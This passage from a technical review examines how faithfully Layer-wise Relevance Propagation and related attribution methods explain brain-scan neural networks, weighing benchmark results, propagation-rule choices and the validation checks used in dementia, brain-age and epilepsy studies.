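In this example, as in the experiment, masking the hippocampus lowers R² to zero. But when the hippocampus is visible, the rest of the brain raises R² from 0.25 to 1. The masking check therefore shows that the target region is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

Siegel and colleagues state in their discussion that performance depends "solely on the target anatomical region", but acknowledge in the supplement that predicting a corrected target requires comparing the region with the rest of the brain. They say this could plausibly explain relevance outside the mask, but consider suppressor variables a technical detail that matters less to medical users than the target region.

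This is a reasonable view of what doctors need from a map, but a weaker basis for calling a highlight false, because a method that traces the network's computation correctly should show suppressor variables. Haufe, a co-author, had previously co-written *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), which presented image benchmarks that measure how often attribution methods assign importance falsely.

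How the benchmark scores suppressor variables depends on how the network uses them. If the network estimates the brain-wide part from tissue everywhere, each voxel gets very little relevance, and the cut at the 99th percentile removes most of it. If it relies on one conspicuous landmark, such as the ventricles, which enlarge as the brain shrinks, the relevance is concentrated there and counts as a false positive. Negative relevance would have shown that the network subtracts the landmark, but once converted to absolute values, it counts against the map as much as positive relevance does.

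The gradient-based maps suggest that the presets were wrong about the ventricles. If the network's estimate of hippocampal volume depended strongly on individual voxels at the edge of the ventricles, SmoothGrad should have shown this too, but its false-positive rate for the hippocampus was 0.00. This evidence is not conclusive, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. A network could depend on a clearly visible boundary and still barely respond when the boundary becomes slightly brighter or darker.

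Siegel and colleagues scored the maps only by location, so the benchmark does not directly test whether a highlighted voxel affects the prediction. Two experiments could test this. Masking everything except the target region and measuring the drop in R² would show how much the rest of the brain contributes. Enlarging or shrinking the ventricles in a scan would show whether the estimate for the hippocampus changes with them.

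### Weighing the three proposed causes

The study did not vary the rules one at a time, so the relative importance of the three proposed causes (dropped negative contributions, a pull towards boundaries, and bright outliers) can only be inferred from comparisons made for other purposes.

The four presets combine two choices for the first layer with two choices for the other convolutions. Averaging the false-positive rates over the eight targets allows a rough comparison of these choices.

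| First layer | Z-plus rule in the other convolutions | Alpha 2, beta 1 in the other convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule as the other convolutions | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Flat rule | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The main evidence that dropping negative contributions causes the pull towards boundaries is the success of input times gradient, which keeps those contributions at full size. But the z-plus and alpha-beta rules also differ from LRP-0 in other ways that could be responsible. The comparison is therefore evidence that the rules are responsible, but it doesn't separate the first two causes.

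Changing from the z-plus rule to the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 brings negative contributions back into the calculation, but it lowered the average rate by only 0.02 to 0.06. For the putamen and the gyrus rectus, the rate without a flat first layer rose. If the complete loss of negative contributions were the only problem, the improvement should have been larger. However, the alpha-beta rule gives negative inputs a fixed total share regardless of their actual strength, so it is a poor substitute for the signed division in LRP-0.

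Regression does not seem to be necessary for the loss to be harmful. The artificial diseases are classification tasks, and in the DenseNet replication LRP failed to reach high alignment in any stage that Siegel and colleagues single out. The rules may still be at fault. To recognise the second disease, a network must detect that a hippocampus is small relative to the rest of the brain, which requires the same subtraction as estimating its corrected volume. Both kinds of task require comparing regions, which may be the important factor.

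Siegel and colleagues observed that the presets seem to favour high-contrast boundaries, such as those of the ventricles and the brain stem. LRP also did disproportionately well when the target was a ventricle, although artefacts remained. One would expect this from a method that tends to highlight the ventricles whatever the target.

The high-contrast targets were also very large, however, and a large target collects more relevance by chance. For this reason, Siegel and colleagues left both structures out of their comparison of small and large targets. They also did not count how many false highlights lay on a boundary. A stronger test would measure the contrast around every voxel and check whether it predicts false relevance after allowing for the distance from the target. Another would compare the false highlights for different targets, which should appear in the same places each time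 if boundaries attract relevance.

False-positive rates were lower with a flat first layer, which is consistent with bright outliers causing some of the false highlights. But on average 36 to 42 per cent of the maps still had a false highlight, and these must have another source.

The flat rule may instead improve the results by letting positive and negative relevance cancel. Siegel and colleagues' smoothing could not cancel them, because they had already taken absolute values. As on photographs, the flat rule helped more with α = 2 and β = 1 than with the z-plus rule.

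White matter lesions are among the brightest tissue on a FLAIR scan, so if the presets amplified bright voxels, they should have had an advantage in the lesion task. SmoothGrad, which does not multiply by intensity, located the lesions best. This result and the success of input times gradient, which does multiply by intensity, make bright outliers the least likely of the three possible causes to be the main one.

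On this evidence, the problem comes mostly from how the presets treat the convolutions, and the first layer makes it worse. The existing comparisons can't show whether lost negative contributions or strong boundaries matter more, and the two may combine if later layers subtract a boundary's effect.

### The verdict on the presets

Siegel and colleagues write that their findings "do not indicate fundamental flaws in the LRP framework itself". They cite the performance of input times gradient as a sign that the principle of propagating relevance works on brain scans. They criticize composites tuned on photographs. Until someone develops rules for brain scans, they recommend using SmoothGrad and treating off-the-shelf LRP as provisional.

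The test supports only this limited conclusion. It covered four presets with default parameters, plus the z-plus rule and LRP-0 applied throughout. It did not include the gamma rule or the box rule, and nobody had fitted the rules to these networks, although Anders and colleagues recommend doing so. Still, a typical user would get the defaults, so their failure matters for studies that relied on them.

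Siegel and colleagues thank Montavon and Samek, two of LRP's developers, for discussions about the implementation. Those discussions make a simple mistake in applying the rules less likely, but they do not imply that either developer endorses the findings.

The separate manuscript on LRP's sensitivity to its settings could help decide between the three causes. A follow-up project, the University of Tübingen's *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, is due to run from 2026 to 2028 and will extend the benchmark to more architectures and clinical patterns.

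## Other tests and patient studies on medical scans

Several other studies report good results with LRP on brain scans, which seems to conflict with the UK Biobank benchmark. However, some used different rules or targets that were easier to see, and some used checks that an inaccurate map could also pass.

### Artificial lesions in real brain slices

In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), Oliveira, Clark and colleagues created a known signal by inserting bright artificial lesions into ordinary brain scans and recording the position of every lesion pixel.

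The scans were two-dimensional T1-weighted slices from about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. To make the lesions, the researchers smoothed random noise, converted it to black and white, and trimmed the result into separate blobs. They sorted the blobs by compactness:

c = 4πA / p²

Here A is the blob's area and p is its perimeter. A circle has a compactness of 1, a square 0.79, and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide 0.26. Blobs with a compactness above 0.8 became regular lesions, and those below 0.4 became irregular ones. Each slice received three to five lesions of one kind, and the networks had to classify whether the slice's lesions were regular or irregular.

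All the networks were VGG-16s. Some had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and others had learned to distinguish men's brain slices from women's. The researchers then retrained the networks on the lesion task, varying the amount retrained from only the first block of layers to the whole network. All the networks were more than 90 per cent accurate except those retrained the least.

To score a map for a slice with n lesion pixels, Oliveira and colleagues took the n pixels with the highest absolute relevance and calculated the fraction that lay inside a lesion. They also scored maps from two edge-detection filters and an untrained network, to see how well a map could do without any training on the task.

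They used the default settings of Captum, a software library, and did not name the LRP rule. Captum's default for convolutional and fully connected layers is the epsilon rule with a tiny constant, which for VGG-16 gives practically the same result as input times gradient.

On the 2,371 test slices that all the networks classified correctly, every method's scores varied widely, with individual maps ranging from very good to very poor even when the network was highly accurate. In an example slice with four irregular lesions, most methods marked most but not all of them. Oliveira and colleagues single out Deconvolution, an older gradient-based method, as particularly noisy, but do not say this about LRP.

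Training on photographs also affected the maps. When the researchers retrained only the early layers, networks first trained on ImageNet gave worse maps with every method. Among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain slices always gave better maps. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet networks kept features for objects such as cats and dogs, which distorted the maps when LRP and similar methods passed activations backwards. Photographs can therefore harm a medical map through both the network's training and the choice of rule, so a fair comparison of rules has to use the same trained network.

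### How inserted lesions differ from anatomy

An inserted lesion is small, bright and clearly bounded, so a method that favours strong edges could do well on it and still fail on a faint region such as a fold of the cortex. The edge filters in the study by Oliveira and colleagues are a useful control for this, because a relevance map that scores no better than a filter provides no evidence about the network.

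The two kinds of lesion also differ only in shape, so a network may rely mainly on their borders, while the ground truth includes their interiors. A round lesion with a radius of 5 pixels covers about 79 pixels, of which about 28 lie in the outermost one-pixel ring. If a network used only that ring, a perfectly faithful map might score as low as 0.36.

Suppressor variables can also lower the score. The researchers multiplied each lesion by the brain tissue beneath it, so a network may use the surrounding pixels to correct for that tissue's brightness. The measure counts relevance on those pixels as an error.

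Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between round and irregular lesions has no direct physiological basis. They would have preferred to compare healthy with lesioned brains, but could not define a ground truth for "healthy". The evidence that a brain has no lesions is spread over all its tissue, so no small region is the correct place for relevance.

Other researchers have reused these images. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for benchmarking explanation methods, includes them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) shrinks the slices to 128 × 128 pixels. Each pixel then covers more than four original pixels, so a one-pixel error matters more.

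### Agreement with published findings

In studies of real diseases, researchers cannot place the signal themselves, so they often compare their maps with earlier findings. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues made an unusually thorough comparison in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* (2024). They trained networks on scans of 854 people with dementia and 854 matched controls, and the networks classified 85 per cent of these people correctly.

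Leonardsen and colleagues averaged the relevance maps of the 697 patients whom the networks had classified correctly, then correlated the average with a reference map. The reference was a meta-analysis of 3,692 locations at which earlier studies had found differences in patients' brains. This approach closely follows earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who had also measured how much thresholded relevance maps overlapped with such a reference.

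They did the same with three kinds of map that should have little to do with dementia. In a second test, they replaced the most relevant parts of each patient's scan with noise, one part at a time, and measured the average fall in the dementia score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Source of the map | Correlation with the reference | Average fall in dementia score |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia network | 0.64 | 0.231 |
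| Network trained to recognise sex | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Untrained network | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Dementia network, given noise instead of scans | 0.12 | −0.001 |

The dementia maps agreed best with the reference, but even an untrained network reached a correlation of 0.40. The shape of the brain probably explains much of this correlation, because the researchers set all relevance outside the brain to zero and the published locations also lie inside it. Any map of brain tissue will therefore agree with the reference to some extent.

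Averaging can also hide errors, because a false highlight that appears in a different place in each patient almost disappears from an average of 697 maps. The UK Biobank benchmark counted false highlights separately for each person, so a method could do badly on it and still produce a good average map.

Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the interpretability of deep learning models for multi-modal neuroimaging*, trained networks to estimate age on scans of 2,637 people, with average errors of 3.4 to 3.9 years. LRP attributed the estimates to enlarged ventricles, wider fluid spaces around the brain, white matter lesions and shrinkage throughout the brain. These are plausible signs of ageing, but ageing affects so much of the brain that nearly any relevance map would agree with the literature. Relevance at the ventricles is especially weak confirmation, because the presets in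 the benchmark seemed to favour the edges of the ventricles whatever the target.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared their relevance maps with maps of white matter lesions. This is a more specific check, because lesions cover limited areas that differ from person to person. But lesions are bright on FLAIR scans, so a method that favours bright tissue could pass this check.

When a map disagrees with the literature, researchers can often find an explanation. Dementia typically damages the hippocampus, but Leonardsen and colleagues were surprised not to find it among their important regions. They suggest that the network detects shrinkage from the gaps around a structure, and that because the network's filters cover wide areas, LRP cannot place relevance precisely. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, found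 that the hippocampus was one of the regions where patients' relevance most exceeded that of healthy people. Both results have reasonable explanations, but comparing a map with the literature hardly tests it if researchers would accept the map with or without the hippocampus.

The literature may also be wrong or incomplete. Oliveira and colleagues avoided expert-drawn labels for this reason. Experts can overlook a pattern that a network has found, so that a correct map seems to contain a false highlight. They can also mark a region that turns out not to matter, which a correct map would seem to miss.

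Studies that use functional scans to identify what a person is doing have a somewhat better reference, because the experimenter assigns the task. Böhle and colleagues cite work by Thomas and colleagues that used LRP to identify brain areas relevant to different tasks. But a task usually activates several areas, and the experimenter does not control which of them the network uses.

When researchers know the source of the signal, they can move the target while keeping the scans the same, and a faithful map should move with it. A comparison with the literature has only one expected answer, so a method may match it just because it always highlights the same structures.

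### How the patient studies chose their rules

Böhle and colleagues trained a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. Three of the four researchers later worked on a network layer that applies different filters to different parts of the brain. They described it in the preprint *Harnessing Spatial Homogeneity of Neuroimaging Data* (Eitel, Weygandt and colleagues, 2020) and then in the journal article *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs* (Eitel, Albrecht and colleagues, 2021).

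*The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* examines networks that estimate age. *Explainable Deep Learning for MRI-Negative Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines patients whose scans had looked normal to radiologists. The two studies used very different propagation rules.

| Study | Rule in the convolutions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Böhle and colleagues | z-plus (β = 0), with checks up to β = 1 | shows all evidence for the disease, even beside healthy tissue |
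| Eitel and colleagues, preprint | α = 5, β = 4 | less prone to rank-1 convergence |
| Eitel and colleagues, journal article | α = 5, β = 4 | worked well in practice |
| Leonardsen and colleagues | flat in the first two, alpha-beta in the others | meaningful results in earlier dementia studies |
| *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* | z-plus, as part of a preset | efficiency of LRP in general |
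| Wang and colleagues | epsilon, ε = 0.00000001 | numerical stability |

Böhle and colleagues gave the most detailed medical reason for setting β to zero. When β is above zero, healthy tissue that lowers the disease score receives negative relevance. Filters that cover this tissue may also cover a small damaged structure nearby, and the negative relevance then partly cancels the structure's positive relevance. They feared this would hide early Alzheimer's disease, which can affect small areas.

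This is a reason to prefer a map that shows all the evidence for the disease, but such a map leaves out healthy tissue that lowered the score.

The researchers repeated the analysis with β = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The maps became sparser as β rose but otherwise looked similar, and the ten regions with the most total relevance stayed much the same. The ranking was less stable when they divided each region's relevance by its average in healthy people. This check covers only the range from z-plus to α = 2 and β = 1. Presets built on both of these rules often produced false highlights in the UK Biobank benchmark, so agreement between the two does not show that either is right.

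The choice of β = 4 only a year later shows that the question was still open. The preprint relies on the convergence results of Sixt and colleagues, although their ResNet-50 still converged considerably at this setting. The network in the brain study had only five convolutional layers, so convergence may have mattered less. A drawback of using α = 5 and β = 4 is that the sum of absolute relevances can grow ninefold at each layer, or 59,049-fold over five layers.

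The journal article kept the value but dropped the theoretical reason for it. The researchers used the maps only to study how local the filters in different layers were, not to identify signs of disease. They noted that others had criticised methods such as LRP for failing to show the features that matter for a task. Errors in the maps matter less for this limited purpose, but the rule could still affect the result. Maps from higher layers were sparser, which the researchers took as evidence that the filters were more local. But relevance from a higher layer passes through the alpha-beta rule more times, and Böhle and colleagues had found that maps become sparser as β rises.

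Leonardsen and colleagues used a composite similar to the two benchmark presets that apply the flat rule to the first layer, but they also applied it to the second convolution. They merged batch normalization into the convolutions and removed the final function that turns the network's output into a probability. An output of zero then meant even odds, so positive relevance was evidence for dementia. They set negative relevance to zero afterwards.

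The brain-age study used LRPSequentialPresetA from iNNvestigate, another software library. This preset is essentially the same as EpsilonPlus, which did poorly in the benchmark.

*The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* corrects for one side effect of conservation. If relevance adds up to the estimated age, an estimate of 60 years gives an average of 0.00005 per voxel in a brain of 1.2 million voxels but 0.00004 in one of 1.5 million. The study therefore divides a region's total relevance by the amount expected for its size. Otherwise, a difference in brain size between groups could look like a difference in what the network used.

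Wang and colleagues came closest to LRP-0 because their constant was tiny, but they passed on only positive relevance at the skip connections. This removes opposing evidence at every block of a residual network, even though the rule in the convolutions keeps it. The benchmark did not test this combination, so the success of input times gradient there does not show that the combination works.

### What the checks can detect

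Böhle and colleagues found much more relevance in patients than in healthy people and counted this as an advantage over Guided Backprop, whose maps were similar for both groups. But conservation largely guarantees this difference. If the relevances add up to the disease score, a patient with a score of 0.9 has three times as much total relevance as a healthy person with a score of 0.3, even if LRP assigns all of it to the wrong parts of the scan.

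They also correlated the relevance in the hippocampus with its volume in patients the network had classified correctly. Smaller hippocampi had more relevance, with a correlation of −0.56 for β = 0 and −0.36 for β = 1. Guided Backprop showed no significant correlation. The researchers took these results as support for a β near zero.

This is better evidence than a plausible average map because it reflects differences between individuals. But conservation may again explain part of the result. People with a smaller hippocampus may have higher disease scores, and a higher score increases relevance everywhere. Among correctly classified patients, the score can vary from 0.5 to 1, so total relevance can double. Correlating hippocampal volume with the hippocampus's share of total relevance would remove this effect. The test set also included only 30 patients, so the differences between β values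 are uncertain.

The strongest check in these patient studies is the masking test by Leonardsen and colleagues. They found the most relevant voxel, replaced a cube of 15 × 15 × 15 voxels around it with random noise, and repeated this until they had masked 20 cubes, which covered at most 1.2 per cent of the volume. The average dementia score started at 0.89 and was 0.23 lower when averaged over the 20 steps. They had also inserted boxes of noise during training, so the network is less likely to have reacted to the noise itself.

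Leonardsen and colleagues warn that this test is partly circular, since regions that matter to the dementia network will affect its predictions more than regions that matter to a sex classifier. This is more of a problem for claims about the disease than for claims about the map, which is meant to show what this network used.

The more serious limitation is that all four kinds of map came from the same LRP composite, so the test cannot show whether input times gradient or SmoothGrad would have found more influential regions. The wide cubes also hide errors of up to about seven voxels in any direction. And a map can pass when its brightest spots are correct, even if it has weaker false highlights elsewhere.

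The researchers then tested whether the maps could help predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. They summarised each map as 64 numbers and added these to the network's dementia score. For predictions five years ahead, this raised the area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, from 0.889 to 0.903, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The maps therefore contained some information that the score did not. This doesn't show that the maps were faithful, because a relevance map also reflects the scan itself. Even a map of edges would reveal shrinkage and might improve the prediction. A fairer comparison would add 64 numbers that summarise the original scans.

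Leonardsen and colleagues also compared maps for dementia patients whom the network had misclassified as healthy with maps for healthy people it had classified correctly, and could not tell the two sets of maps apart by eye. A clinician therefore could not use the map to spot a missed case of dementia.

Wang and colleagues tested how much their results depended on a cut-off. They had 101 patients and 101 controls, and their network was 76 per cent accurate. For each voxel, they added up the relevance across patients and multiplied the sum by the number of patients in whom it was positive. They rescaled the resulting map from 0 to 1, then scored each of 111 brain regions by the fraction of its voxels above the cut-off.

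Raising the cut-off from 0.545 to 0.550 nearly reversed the ranking of the regions. The rank correlation was −0.855, and the two top-20 lists had no regions in common. The average score fell from 0.78 to 0.15. Rankings at higher cut-offs were much more consistent. The researchers reported their results at 0.550, where nine of the top ten regions were in the temporal lobe or its inner structures, as expected for this form of epilepsy.

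The reversal probably occurred because some voxels had negative combined relevance, so rescaling moved zero to about 0.547. Suppose that 30 per cent of region A's voxels lie clearly above this level and 30 per cent clearly below it, while for region B both figures are 10 per cent. The remaining voxels lie at 0.547. A cut-off just below this level then gives A a score of 70 per cent and B 90 per cent, while a cut-off just above it gives A 30 per cent and B 10 per cent.

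If this happened, the top regions may be those where relevance was strongest in either direction, rather than those that most supported a diagnosis of epilepsy. Wang and colleagues say their regional results depend on the method and call for tests with other LRP settings.

### How rarely researchers test their maps

Most studies check their maps less than these do. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* covers 32 studies published between 2018 and May 2026. Only four evaluated their maps with quantitative measures designed for that purpose, such as localisation or perturbation scores. None of the five studies that used LRP did so.

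All five LRP studies in the review used brain scans. Three used magnetic resonance imaging, for Alzheimer's disease, multiple sclerosis and brain age. The other two used SPECT, which images a radioactive tracer, for Parkinson's disease. The review therefore provides no evidence of how well LRP works on scans of other organs. Researchers have applied LRP to tissue slides, but these are flat colour images, more like photographs than volumetric scans.

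These counts are rough because the review left out some relevant work, including the dementia study by Leonardsen and colleagues and its masking test. The review also did not record why researchers chose a propagation rule. In the patient studies described here, nobody chose a rule by testing it on scans where the source of the signal was known.

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) surveys about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025. It reports that researchers often choose an explanation method without considering its known weaknesses, and that most of the methods came from computer vision.

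Displaying maps as flat slices makes errors harder to notice, because a false highlight far from the expected region may not appear in any of the slices chosen for publication. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 29 of the 30 studies whose networks processed whole volumes showed the maps mainly as slices.

### Positive results and the benchmark's criticism

The lesion study by Oliveira and colleagues is consistent with the UK Biobank benchmark. The study's default rule gives nearly the same map as input times gradient, which also did well in the benchmark. The study provides no evidence for presets that use the z-plus or alpha-beta rule in the convolutions.

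The type of task cannot fully explain the other positive results. Most of the patient studies used classification, but LRP also did poorly on the benchmark's classification tasks, at least in the DenseNet replication.

Dementia may be an easier target than the benchmark's small, isolated regions. It causes shrinkage in many places, including around the ventricles, so a map biased towards high-contrast boundaries will often highlight tissue that the network uses. This could explain why a composite similar to the failed presets passed the masking test. The test result is good evidence that the brightest parts of the dementia maps mattered to the network, but it does not show that the same composite would work for a small target with faint edges.

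The correlation with hippocampal volume and the comparison with white matter lesions offer weaker support, because differences in the disease score or in brightness could also produce these results. The regional findings on brain age and epilepsy are supported mainly by their plausibility. The relevance around the ventricles for brain age is particularly doubtful because of the z-plus preset, and the epilepsy ranking depends heavily on the cut-off.

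Repeating the masking test with SmoothGrad and input times gradient would show whether the dementia composite has any advantage over them. Leonardsen and colleagues have published their trained networks and code, so other researchers with access to the scans could do this without training new networks.
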